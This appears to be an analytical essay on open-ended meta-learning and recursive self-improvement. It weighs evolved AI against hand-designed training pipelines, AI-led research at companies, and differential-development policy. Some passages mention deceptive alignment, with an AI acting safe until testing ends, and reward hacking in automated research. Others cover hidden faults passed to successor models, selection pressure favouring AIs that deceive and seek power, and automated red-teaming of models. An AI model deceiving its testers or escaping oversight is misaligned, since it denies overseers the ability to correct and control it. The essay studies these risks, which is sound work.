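With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 distinct tasks at a cost of about $0.10 each. Some of the failures were surprisingly basic. When asked to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise them and replace "dog" with "cat", GPT-4o did the first two but left "dog" in. Human reviewers judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The automatic scores mostly matched human judgments (an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect), but they were slightly too high and less reliable on very difficult tasks, which may matter most for testing a very capable system.

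When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the scientist instead, it found 2,873 tasks for GPT-4o, many of them more creative and unusual. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend using several scientist models. The models' mistakes wouldn't be fully independent, but using several is a practical way to get closer to the fresh tests in the table. The experiments covered short text tasks, so they don't show whether the method would expose an agent that was hiding its goals.

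Later researchers have also found it useful to reward variety. In *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026), a search that aimed for diverse failures found fewer failures than an ordinary one, but more types of failure, in all five systems tested. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) used reinforcement learning instead of evolution to write questions about images, and found more varied failures than the methods it was compared with. *ProbeLLM* (2026) groups a model's failures into clusters, and the number of clusters correlated strongly with the model's error rate (0.864). A model that fails often therefore tends to fail in many ways, and fixing one of them may leave most of the failures in place.

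In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune gives this kind of work as one of his reasons for continuing. He has co-founded a company, Recursive Superintelligence, to develop self-improving AI, and argues that open-ended methods can find weaknesses in frontier models and help to patch them automatically. There is good evidence that these methods can find weaknesses. Rainbow Teaming only partly supports the claim about patching, since a new search still found many successful attacks after the patch.

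This is a benefit of open-ended search, but not a reason to prefer evolved AI. Llama 2 and GPT-4o were trained in hand-designed pipelines, and their developers could use these methods without evolving anything except the tests. The methods might work better on models like these, because an agent that evolved without human language couldn't read the prompts.

### The argument from animal breeding

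People have bred animals for good behaviour for thousands of years, and the results are relevant to a long-running dispute about AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for years that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, often compares training to natural selection. Evolution selected our ancestors for reproduction, but people use contraception, so he doesn't expect that training an AI towards a goal will make it want that goal.

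In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano (2022) replied that animal breeding is a better analogy, because people can deliberately shape what they train. He thought that humans bred for friendliness and corrigibility, meaning a willingness to accept correction, would quite likely have both traits, at least up to present human levels of ability. He thought the breeding programme might not break down until far beyond those levels if the smartest of the friendly humans carefully ran it at each stage.

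Fox breeding offers some support for the idea that selection can favour safe systems. Ecoffet and colleagues cite an experiment that produced tame foxes in only 30 generations as evidence that the products of an open-ended process can respond well to later shaping. But they also give examples of people intervening in nature and regretting it. An attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia to control a pest did great ecological damage without controlling it. The fox breeders could choose the parents of every generation, which nobody could do for toads in the wild.

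AI developers may not always have that control either. In a 2026 debate in the journal *PNAS*, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry distinguished "breeder" settings, in which people control the evolution of AI, from open "ecosystem" settings. Most discovery loops are breeder settings, but Bejjani and colleagues' simulated world was closer to an ecosystem, because the agents' own survival decided which of them reproduced. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues report that their critic agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but thinks they overstate how close it is. They answer that uncertainty is no reason to delay affordable precautions. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026), Rana and Singh want regulators to have a measurable way to tell when a system has become evolvable enough to need special controls.

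Markets can also select AI systems without anyone planning it. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition between companies and between militaries will favour AI agents that deceive people and gain power. This pressure would also affect models from hand-designed pipelines, since companies copy and build on whichever models succeed. Hendrycks proposes limiting what agents can do and creating institutions that encourage cooperation. Designers of a simulated world could similarly reward cooperation within it.

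Even breeders with full control can select only for behaviour they can see. An AI capable of deceptive alignment could act safe until testing ends, whereas a fox can't fake tameness for the length of an experiment. Christiano accepts this part of the pessimists' case. In the programme he imagines, the breeders get smarter along with the people they breed, which partly solves the problem. For AI, the testers and their tools would have to improve at least as fast as the systems they test.

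Breeding also changes traits that nobody meant to change. People bred pugs and bulldogs for their looks and produced dogs that struggle to breathe. Those breeders started with a familiar, social animal that varies within fairly narrow limits. A search that can alter an AI's architecture and learning rule has far more room to produce side effects that its makers don't know to look for.

Even if selection succeeds, it isn't clear that the resulting system would be safe at a much higher level of intelligence. The LessWrong post *selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* points out that dogs have lower stress hormones than wolves and respond strongly to human faces, but a superintelligent dog might decide to replace us with better owners. The post suggests continuing to breed for good values as intelligence increases, which again depends on being able to recognise them.

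The post defends the breeding analogy but argues that gradient descent instills values better than breeding does. A breeder has to wait for useful variation to appear, while gradient descent adjusts every parameter in response to each training example. A language model can also learn from human text what people would want from an ideal companion, a concept that a dog's genes don't contain.

If this is right, the breeding argument defends pipelines better than it defends evolving agents from scratch. Both methods let people choose what to reward, but the pipeline gives them finer control and a model that already contains a good deal of information about human values.

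## Whether open-ended meta-learning will reach the frontier

A dangerous way of building AI adds little to total danger if nobody uses it for the most capable systems. In 2019, Clune expected the manual path to produce better and more useful AI in the near to middle term, but he tentatively thought AI-generating algorithms were more likely to reach general AI first.

### Clune's forecast and the record since

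Clune was right about the near term, because hand-designed pipelines produced the language models that now lead the field. His reasons for his longer-term forecast have held up less well.

One of Clune's reasons was that an AI-GA could use as much computing power as anyone could supply. He cited the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that simple methods able to exploit massive computation tend to win in the end. Pipelines turned out to have the same advantage. Predicting the next word is a very simple objective, and developers kept getting better models by adding text, parameters and chips. Hughes and colleagues, who want more research on open-ended systems, still credit the recent surge in AI's general abilities mainly to training foundation models on internet-scale data.

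Clune also expected the manual path to become unmanageably complex, because his long list of building blocks included planning, causal reasoning and theory of mind (understanding what others think). Language models needed far fewer hand-made parts. Engineers designed some items on the list, such as attention and skip connections, but any planning ability a language model has came from training. The success of current pipelines therefore comes largely from the trend Clune described, in which learned systems replace hand-made ones, even though people still write the training process.

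He expected that trend to reach the training process too, starting with architectures. In 2019, a network found by architecture search held the record on ImageNet, a well-known image recognition test, and he thought such searches would replace human designers over the following years and decades. That hasn't happened in the best-documented pipeline, Olmo 3's, where people chose the architecture and used automated search mostly for smaller matters such as learning rates and training data selection.

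Nobody can yet say for certain whether the longer-term forecast was wrong. Someone who thinks today's best models are already roughly as smart as people would say the manual path has won, but by a stricter standard neither path has succeeded yet. Clune also pointed out that a general AI from one path could speed up research on the other, which makes it harder to name a winner.

### A learning rule that people didn't write

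The best evidence that search can replace hand-made parts of training is the reinforcement learning rule that Oh and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. Five years earlier, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* had called it an open question whether search could find alternatives to basic concepts that researchers had worked out by hand over many years. One such concept is the value function, an agent's estimate of how much reward it can expect from its current situation.

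The newer system, DiscoRL, trains many agents under a shared rule and uses a meta-gradient to improve that rule. Each agent has a policy for choosing actions and also makes some extra predictions. Nobody tells the agent what these predictions should be about. The meta-network, which holds the rule, uses the agent's predictions and rewards to define a loss L, a number that the agent should make smaller. The agent then adjusts its parameters θ to reduce that loss:

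θ ← θ − α · ∂L/∂θ

Here α is the step size. The system finds the meta-gradient by working back through these updates and calculating how a different loss would have made the agents perform better.

A toy case with one parameter shows why a learned rule can differ from one a person would write. An agent starts at θ = 0 and earns the most reward at θ = 3. The rule sets a target η through the loss L = (θ − η)²/2, and the agent makes a single update with step size α = 0.5, which moves it halfway to the target, to θ = 0.5η. A person might set the target at 3, but the agent would then stop at 1.5. The outer loop would learn to set the target at 6, because that takes the agent to 3.

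The team discovered the first version of the rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games. According to *Paper Notes: Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), it scored 13.86 on those games, beating earlier hand-designed rules. The score is an average over the middle half of the results, and researchers usually scale Atari scores so that random play gets 0 and a human player gets 1.

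The search had used the same games, so the results on new ones are more informative. Oh and colleagues tested Disco57 without further adjustment on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and on DMLab-30, a set of tasks in three-dimensional worlds. They then added both sets to the search to produce a second version, Disco103. They also used both versions to train agents for Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, games that neither search had included. Across the benchmarks, the learned rules beat the best existing methods or were competitive with them. The rules improved as the number, variety and complexity of the environments in the search increased.

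The extra predictions carried useful information about upcoming events, such as large rewards and how uncertain the agent would soon be about its actions. The search had therefore found concepts of its own, which partly answers the question from 2020.

However, people still decided that agents should make predictions and learn by gradient descent, and they chose the environments and rewards. The tests were also all games or game-like tasks, so they don't show that a learned rule would beat GRPO at training a language model.

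Researchers are also starting to use language models to search for learning rules. In *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs*, AlphaEvolve found new algorithms that outperformed the best existing ones in games with hidden information. Goldie and colleagues compared several ways to meta-learn reinforcement learning algorithms, and suggest that many systems could benefit from a language model in the loop.

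### Does superhuman AI have to be open-ended?

Hughes and colleagues claim in their paper's title that open-endedness is essential for artificial superhuman intelligence, which they define as AI that can do a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match. If they are right, frontier AI will eventually have to become open-ended, however well hand-designed pipelines are doing now.

Hughes and colleagues argue that a model trained on a fixed collection of text can learn a great deal of what people already know, but that developers may soon run out of high-quality text. To go further, a system has to propose explanations, test them against evidence, discard the bad ones and decide what to learn from next. Hughes and colleagues think foundation models now make this practical. Earlier open-ended searches struggled to produce things that were both new and interesting to people, but foundation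 models have absorbed human ideas of what is interesting and can make sensible changes to existing examples.

This is a good argument for adding open-ended discovery to AI systems, but not for letting a search design the learner. AlphaGo, one of the paper's examples, kept finding strategies that beat even people who had studied its earlier ones, and humans wrote its learning algorithm. A hand-designed pipeline could similarly produce an AI scientist that makes discoveries for years without an outer loop changing how it learns.

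The word "essential" is also too strong. Under the paper's formal definition, an open-ended system must always go on to produce something even less predictable. AdA began to run out of surprises after about a month, and an AI could do the same after surpassing people at every task. Hughes and colleagues allow for systems that are open-ended only for a limited time, and the argument is more convincing if superhuman AI needs to be open-ended only for that long.

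Clune also argued that AI needs an endless supply of new environments. No amount of practice at Go or virtual soccer will teach an agent to drive or write poetry, he pointed out, because the world it practises in never changes. Developers found another source of variety in human text. If they run out of good text, his argument will become more important again.

### Byrnes's case for human-written learning algorithms

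Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, argued that people will write the learning algorithm of a general AI themselves. He was criticising a common picture of AI development that has three parts:

- An automated search finds an inner algorithm, as evolution found the human brain.
- The search does the real design work, so people don't understand how the inner algorithm learns.
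- The inner algorithm is the general AI, and it can keep learning and solving problems after the search has stopped.

Byrnes thought any two of these might be true, but not all three. He accepted architecture search, for example, because it adjusts a few settings in an algorithm that people designed and understand. He also used "outer algorithm" more broadly than meta-learning researchers do, to include the ordinary gradient descent that trains a single network.

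He preferred to compare the human genome to the source code of an AI project. In this comparison, a person's lifetime of learning corresponds to a training run, and the engineers who write the code correspond to evolution.

Byrnes's first argument is partly historical. The Wright brothers borrowed ideas from soaring birds, but they didn't breed thousands of generations of flying machines. Similarly, people invented all the well-known learning algorithms. He thinks this is because automated design works best for things that need little compute to run and are very complicated, such as a program that recognises trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms, by contrast, can take weeks to run on a large cluster and rest on a few simple principles.

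Slow feedback is another obstacle. If each candidate has to learn about the world from scratch, one trial could take weeks or months. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 candidates train at once for a month and the search keeps the best one. Choosing one out of 100 provides at most log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits of information, so 60 monthly rounds over five years would provide at most about 400 bits, enough to specify about 50 characters of code. Byrnes expects that programmers in this position would study each result and think of improvements instead of waiting for the search.

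A search could save time by carrying knowledge over from one candidate to the next. But then people would have to design the format in which the AI stores its knowledge, and that format determines much of how the AI works.

Finally, an algorithm that nobody understands will probably run slowly. A neural network that mostly multiplies matrices could learn to sort a list, but it would use far more computation than a standard sorting program. Engineers who know that a system needs to sort lists can give it that program. Byrnes thinks a human-designed system might therefore run orders of magnitude faster, and that its makers would also save the computation needed to search for an algorithm.

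DiscoRL is the clearest counterexample to the historical argument. Byrnes wrote that he knew of no attempt to design a learning algorithm from scratch that had produced state-of-the-art results. DiscoRL has now produced some, although people built the framework around it. It also avoids much of the feedback problem, because a meta-gradient gives a direction of change for every parameter in the rule, which is far more information than which candidate won. A rule discovered with small agents also works for larger ones. Byrnes's argument is stronger for a search that has to train full-size language models from scratch.

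Language models only partly match his expectations. People wrote their training algorithms, as he expected. But he doubted that training would produce a network that both starts with broad knowledge and can keep extending it without further training, and he called this the weakest part of his case. One of his reasons was that training does little to teach a network to read a textbook whose contents it already knows. Modern models know a great deal and can also learn from documents they have never seen, at least until their context fills up. How far that ability extends is still unclear.

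His argument also applies if the engineers are AIs. He contrasts blind search with the usual engineering approach of forming hypotheses, running small tests and using whatever tools are available. An AI can work that way too, so his reasons for doubting evolution are also reasons to expect AIs to improve training pipelines.

### Companies that want AI to improve itself

The new companies in this field have mostly chosen that approach. The best known is Recursive Superintelligence, which Clune co-founded. It came out of stealth in May 2026, having raised more than $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion, according to Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise* (2026). GV (Google's venture capital arm) and Greycroft led the investment, and the chip makers Nvidia and AMD also invested. The company had fewer than 30 employees.

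Richard Socher, formerly chief scientist at Salesforce, is the chief executive. The Next Web (2026) lists seven other founders, including Clune, Josh Tobin from OpenAI, Yuandong Tian from Meta and Alexey Dosovitskiy, who helped invent a widely used image recognition network. Another is Tim Rocktäschel, a co-author of the paper by Hughes and colleagues, so two founders had argued for open-ended AI in print before they helped start the company.

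The Decoder reports that Recursive plans to build AI that improves AI and later apply the same approach to other sciences. An Amazon press release about a $410 million computing agreement describes a system that proposes ideas, runs experiments, validates the results and uses what it learns to choose the next experiment. Based on what Olmo 3 cost to train, $410 million would buy about 150 complete training runs of that size, or roughly 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total. That is plenty for testing changes to small pipelines, but far less than the 10⁴¹ FLOP in Cotra's estimate for natural evolution.

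Recursive published its early work in June 2026 as *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*. Its system follows many lines of research at once, keeps useful information from earlier experiments and combines promising branches. It checks for reward hacking and for results that might be due to chance before accepting an improvement. The company tested the system on benchmarks for better training algorithms, faster training and more efficient use of hardware, and released material from the runs.

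It chose those benchmarks partly because they have clear scores and little random variation. Good results on them are real progress, since cheaper training helps every later experiment. But they are weaker evidence about research where the hard part is deciding what to measure, such as making a model's goals safer.

Other companies have similar aims. Mirendil, a startup co-founded by two former Anthropic researchers and valued at $1 billion, wants to give independent laboratories access to self-improving AI (Wright, 2026, *Don’t Be Afraid of Self-Improving AI, Says a16z-Backed Startup Mirendil*). In *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence*, the Japanese company Sakana AI describes a cycle in which its models power an "AI Scientist" that builds better models. These plans involve automating the work of AI researchers, not evolving minds from simple creatures in a simulated world.

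### How much AI research does AI already lead?

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise it, according to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026). The estimate is rough because it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. OpenAI announced the same month that it had built an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks.

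The share of work that AI leads differs from how much it speeds up research. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The true effect could be smaller, because Claude's work takes time and people have to check it, or larger, because Claude also helps with the other 74%.

The research organisation METR tried to measure the overall effect in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, it examined internal performance data, computing and staffing records and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the results. Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this.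 It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. If both figures are right, then without AI assistance the models would have improved about 1.2 times as fast as before.

Those figures are quite uncertain. Depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and it fell to 1.4 times when the analysis included other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders have to take much of the assessment on trust. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Anthropic commissioned the assessment and was about to sell shares to the public.

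Even so, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the following year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes AI will get better at the parts of research it currently does badly. Der Spiegel (2026) describes two of them. People still decide which part of the code AI should improve, and developers have to check AI's results because it often can't tell whether they are good. Without a reliable way to detect bad results, recursive self-improvement may not get past the first round.

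In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

### Which kind of search is reaching the frontier

"Open-ended meta-learning will reach the frontier" could mean at least three things, and the evidence for them differs greatly:

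| Possible outcome | What the search changes | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution from scratch | Whole agents, starting with no human data | Small simulations such as Bejjani and colleagues' |
| Learned parts inside pipelines | Update rules, architectures, data mixtures | DiscoRL on games; searches for settings and data in Olmo 3 |
| AI researchers redesigning pipelines | Training code, data, experiments and recipes | Claude's share of Anthropic's research; Recursive's system; Shi and colleagues' automated post-training |

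Evolution from scratch looks very unlikely to produce the first systems powerful enough to be dangerous. It would have to make up for everything pretraining gets from human text, and the companies with the most money and chips are investing in other methods. Training pipelines already use learned components for small choices and will probably use more of them, but a pipeline can adopt a better update rule and otherwise stay much the same.

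The evidence supports the outcome in which AI systems acting as researchers redesign training pipelines. This is already happening at a leading company, it builds on models the company has anyway, and it avoids most of the obstacles Byrnes described. Clune's forecast may therefore come partly true in an unexpected way, with hand-designed pipelines producing the AI that automates the design work.

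The extra danger from each route depends partly on how likely that route is to produce the first very powerful systems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that evolution from scratch has a 1% chance of producing them and would make them three times as dangerous as a human-led pipeline would, while AI-led redesign has a 60% chance and would make them only 20% more dangerous. Measured in units of the danger from a human-led pipeline, evolution from scratch then adds 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 to the expected danger. AI-led redesign adds 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, which is six times as much, because it is so much more likely.

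### Does AI-led research count as open-ended meta-learning?

Clune now treats "self-improving AI" as another name for AI-generating algorithms (AI-GAs), so he would presumably say yes. In 2019 he described an AI-GA as bootstrapping itself from scratch. He accepted that it would need some human-made parts, but a language model trained on trillions of words is a very large one.

AI-led research is meta-learning when it changes how the next model learns. If Claude proposes a new training method, tests it on small models and keeps it because they learn faster, it is running an outer loop over learners. Fixing a bug in a website or making a chip run faster is not meta-learning. Anthropic's 26% doesn't separate these kinds of work, so the meta-learning share must be smaller.

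Much of this research also isn't open-ended yet. People choose the goals, and benchmarks with fixed scores are the kind of final objective that open-ended search is supposed to avoid. The research would be more open-ended if the AI chose its own questions and decided which results were interesting enough to build on, which is roughly what Recursive wants.

A definition broad enough to count AI-led research as an outer loop would also count the whole field of machine learning, because human researchers have spent decades proposing learning algorithms, testing them and building on the ones that worked. Every hand-designed pipeline would then be the product of an outer loop. Fortune quotes John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, making a similar point about self-improvement, that people have for years used each generation of models to help write the code for the next.

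The main difference is how much people decide and understand, which is a matter of degree, so it makes more sense to ask which dangers of outer loops apply to AI-led research. Clune's warning about brutal competition for survival mostly doesn't apply, because both the AI that proposes changes and the models it helps build learn from human text. Reward hacking is still a danger, and so is the possibility that new designs could appear faster than people can study them.

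AI-led research could also pass faults from one model to the next, because a model with a hidden fault might help write the training data, tests and code for its successor. Anthropic has described a scenario in which self-improvement goes as fast as computing power allows, and The Decoder reports the company's concern that rare cases of misalignment could compound, becoming more frequent and harder to understand. Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine also edited their successors, but their foundation model stayed fixed, whereas in a laboratory the foundation model itself changes.

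### What would change the forecast

Evolution from scratch would deserve much more attention if agents with no human data learned to do varied, useful tasks at a cost anywhere near that of pretraining. An early sign would be an environment generator that kept producing new skills for years instead of running out after a month. A shortage of good training text would make either result more likely by giving companies more reason to pursue it.

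The forecast for learned parts depends on whether they work at full scale. If a leading language model trained with a learned update rule clearly beat the same model trained with a human-written rule, other companies would probably adopt the learned rule within months. They would then rely on a rule that nobody fully understands, even though people still chose every stage of the pipeline.

AI-led research could also stall. METR's estimate mostly concerns tasks with clear answers, and the gains might be much smaller on research that is harder to score. Large experiments could become the bottleneck, since an AI needs chips to test its ideas no matter how quickly it produces them. Governments and companies might also agree to slow down. But if Claude's share keeps rising and people stop checking most of its results, a laboratory's ordinary work will become the largest outer loop in AI.

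## What differential-development reasoning recommends

Governments, funders and companies can try to slow a dangerous route to AI, pay to make it safer, or leave it alone. The best choice depends partly on how it affects the other routes. The principle of differential development is a way to think about that choice when nobody can stop a technology completely.

### The principle

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology that could make a lot of money. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but not for self-replicating machines that destroy living things, because a single breach could be fatal. But people have some power over how quickly technologies arrive and in what order, so Bostrom proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial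 ones, especially those that reduce the danger from others. In biology, for example, this means promoting vaccines and sensors while delaying biological weapons.

Bostrom returned to the idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which the forum post *Differential technological development* quotes at length. Scientists often object that if a technology is feasible, somebody will develop it whatever one policymaker does. Bostrom replied that even if this is true, funding can affect when the technology arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances, all of which matter.

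In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) recommend advancing safety, defensive and substitute technologies. For outer loops, a safety technology might be the anchoring that limits random drift in ES. A defensive technology would better protect the computer systems that a runaway agent might attack. A substitute does a similar job with less danger, as when a company evolves a scheduling program instead of an agent that rewrites itself. In a working-paper version (2022), they add that the approach can still help late in the spread of a harmful technology.

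It can be hard to tell which technologies are safe. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, gives the example of a missile shield, which sounds purely defensive but may make a country more willing to strike first because it no longer fears retaliation. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting, because it could advise on policy and help people build defences against dangerous nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would list it today, and he recommends that people with different views reassess such judgments regularly.

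### When it helps to favour one route

Sandbrink and colleagues say differential development is practical only if people can foresee a technology's effects and influence its timing. Choosing between two routes to AI also requires that work on one doesn't help the other too much.

Differential-development reasoning can favor one route over the other only if they differ in danger. They probably do for agents evolved from scratch, mainly because those agents would lack human data. The evidence of a difference is much weaker for fine-tuning with evolution strategies (ES).

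Funders also have the least influence over the research where it would matter most. In 2019, Clune estimated that tens of thousands of researchers were on the manual path and very few were working on AI-GAs, so a single large grant could have changed AI-GA research. Research on evolution from scratch is still small enough for a grant to change it, but it is unlikely to produce the first very powerful systems. AI-led research is much more likely to do so, and the companies behind it have so much money that a charitable foundation could hardly change its speed, though a government might.

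The biggest difficulty is that progress on one route spills over to the other. Bostrom discussed a similar problem with brain emulation, the copying of a human brain in software. Attempts at it might first produce "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows ideas from the brain without copying it faithfully. He thought that would probably be bad, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of part of his book. Clune likewise expected AI-GA research to produce many innovations that the manual path could use. The update rule that Oh and colleagues discovered is already available to anyone building a pipeline. Funding or blocking such research therefore speeds up or slows down both routes.

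### A simple model

Let q be the chance that the open-ended route produces the first very powerful systems. Let r_O be the risk of catastrophe if it does, and r_P the risk if pipelines get there first. Then

expected risk = q × r_O + (1 − q) × r_P

Suppose that q is 0.10, r_O is 0.30 and r_P is 0.20 (these numbers are invented). The expected risk is 0.03 + 0.18 = 0.21. The table shows how different effects of a research programme would change this risk.

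| Effect of the research | q | r_O | r_P | Expected risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.2100 |
| Speeds up the open-ended route | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.2120 |
| Speeds it up and makes it safer | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.2084 |
| The same, but leaves everyone less time to prepare | 0.12 | 0.273 | 0.203 | 0.2114 |
| Speeds it up and makes both routes safer | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.1996 |

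Research can therefore make the more dangerous route more likely and still reduce the total risk, if it makes that route safe enough. The safety gain has to be at least

(increase in q) × (r_O − r_P) / (new q) = 0.02 × 0.10 / 0.12 ≈ 0.017

so r_O has to fall from 0.30 to about 0.283 or lower.

The formula leaves out two things that could easily matter more than the change in q. One is faster progress overall. If the research brings powerful AI closer by either route, there is less time for safety work, and r_O and r_P both rise. In the fourth row, a rise of 0.3 percentage points in each would cancel the benefit.

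The other is spillover, which can help or hurt. With the starting numbers, cutting r_P by one percentage point reduces total risk nine times as much as cutting r_O by one point, because pipelines are nine times as likely to come first. To reduce total risk equally, a dollar spent on making the open-ended route safer has to cut r_O by nine times as much as a dollar spent on pipelines cuts r_P. That could happen if hardly anyone has worked on the problem and easy improvements remain. If q, the probability that the open-ended route comes first, were only 0.01, the factor would be 99. Safety research that works on both routes avoids this problem.

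The model also treats learned update rules and populations of evolved creatures as one route with a single value of q, although they have little in common. It counts only catastrophe and omits the benefits of getting powerful AI sooner, which are a large part of Clune's case.

### Clune's case for going ahead

In 2019 Clune asked why he should publish a paper that might draw people to the more dangerous path. He answered that technology has generally done more good than harm, though he admitted this one might be an exception. He also thought society would be better prepared if it knew about the path, and he found it hard to imagine that people wouldn't pursue it if it proved the fastest.

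Clune still holds similar views in 2026. He writes that he has lost sleep over the risks but expects the benefits to outweigh them, because superintelligence might cure all diseases, create great abundance, and give everyone an excellent education almost for free.

Those are good reasons to want superintelligence, but they don't favour one way of building it. If pipelines would eventually bring the same benefits, the open-ended route's main advantage is that it might bring them sooner. How much that matters depends on how much weight we give future generations. *Superintelligence 27* notes that speed matters a great deal if we care mainly about people alive now, since many of them will die within the next century and advanced technology might save them. Someone who gives equal weight to future generations should care much more about avoiding a catastrophe than about getting the benefits a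 few years earlier.

Clune also argued that even if AI-GAs have only a 1–5% chance of being first, they should get a corresponding share of research money. That rule would be reasonable if only the chance of success mattered, but if AI-GAs are more dangerous, funding that makes them more likely to be first also increases the risk. Clune recognised this and made his recommendation conditional on the benefits outweighing the risks. Someone who doubts that they do could still accept the 1–5% figure as a reason to fund safety research on AI-GAs, which Clune called essential.

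Clune's argument that open-ended search can expose weaknesses in AI models is a good reason to fund such searches, which could reduce r_P without raising q very much. The argument does little to justify building self-improving AI, because the searches don't require it.

### Does inevitability mean careful people should join?

Clune thinks humanity will inevitably make self-improving AI, and that the best thing he can do is help it go well. In 2019 he said he struggled to think of a powerful technology that people hadn't invented soon after they became able to.

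Nielsen offers a partial counterexample. Opposition plausibly stopped or greatly delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them too expensive to develop, though it didn't stop nuclear power. He compares bans to the locks on his house, which are worth having even though they wouldn't keep out a determined burglar. EM360Tech reports that Anthropic has also said recursive self-improvement isn't inevitable.

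Even if Clune is right, one more laboratory could still make a difference. If nothing could change how or when the technology arrives, joining would be harmless but pointless. Clune believes careful people can change how it arrives. They can presumably also change when, and a company with hundreds of millions of dollars to spend on self-improving AI is likely to make it arrive sooner.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful laboratory that joins the race has a 10% chance of building the system first, in place of a careless one. The careful laboratory's system would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the careless one's a 30% chance. Joining therefore reduces the total risk by 0.10 × (0.30 − 0.20) = 0.01, or one percentage point. But if the careful laboratory's work also speeds up the whole field enough to add two points to the risk, staying out would be safer. The claim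 that someone will build the system anyway is therefore a better argument for joining to work on safety than for joining to work on capabilities.

The argument also appeals to people who would like to join anyway. Bostrom noticed that scientists say a technology is coming regardless when someone proposes to cut their funding, but almost never when someone proposes to increase it. Self-interest may explain this. If a technology will harm everyone but bring a small benefit to the country that develops it, even a fairly altruistic person might decide to take the benefit, since the harm will happen anyway.

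None of this shows that Clune is insincere. He has advised governments on AI risk for years and co-wrote a paper in *Science* that called for more attention to it. But every laboratory can think of itself as the careful one, so outsiders need evidence besides good intentions. They could ask what share of a laboratory's computing power goes to safety, what results would make it stop, and who would check.

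### Can one group's restraint make a difference?

If one laboratory stops, the effect depends mostly on how far ahead it is. If the leader stops and its closest rival is four months behind, progress at the frontier pauses for about four months. The delay could be longer if the rival had been relying on the leader's ideas. A laboratory in fifth place would have almost no direct effect by stopping, though it might make an agreement among the others easier.

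Restraint matters most when nobody else can quickly take over. ASML has a near-monopoly on the most advanced chip-printing machines, and in 2018 the US government pressed it to restrict sales to China. Nielsen thinks copying ASML's technology might take well over a decade. By contrast, anyone with a good foundation model and about $22,000 could have run something like the Darwin Gödel Machine.

Willison (2026) quotes a proposal by the AI researcher Jeremy Howard for companies that want to slow self-improvement. The laboratory with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier research but would give everyone else access. Howard says the frontier then couldn't advance, by definition, but that is true only until someone else uses the model to build a better one. The rule would still prevent the leader from using its best model to get further ahead, which is Howard's other aim.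 Howard himself doesn't want to slow self-improvement and would prefer to make it as open as possible.

In June 2026, Anthropic urged AI laboratories, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models begin to build their own successors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*). Anthropic wasn't asking any laboratory to stop alone, according to EM360Tech.

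That leaves a problem if every company waits for the others. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks, wants Anthropic to stop its drive for self-improvement immediately and push for a law that would make its competitors stop too. These proposals work better together, since a leader that stopped alone would probably gain only a few months, and a law could make the pause last. But the law would have to pass quickly and cover competitors in other countries.

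### Opposition to fully autonomous self-improvement

Aguirre was responding to Anthropic's use of Claude in its own research. In the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he warns that people will lose the ability to monitor, understand and control AI systems if those systems improve themselves autonomously or build their own successors. Those who signed a separate statement against the company's plans include the psychologist Steven Pinker and co-founders of xAI and Hugging Face.

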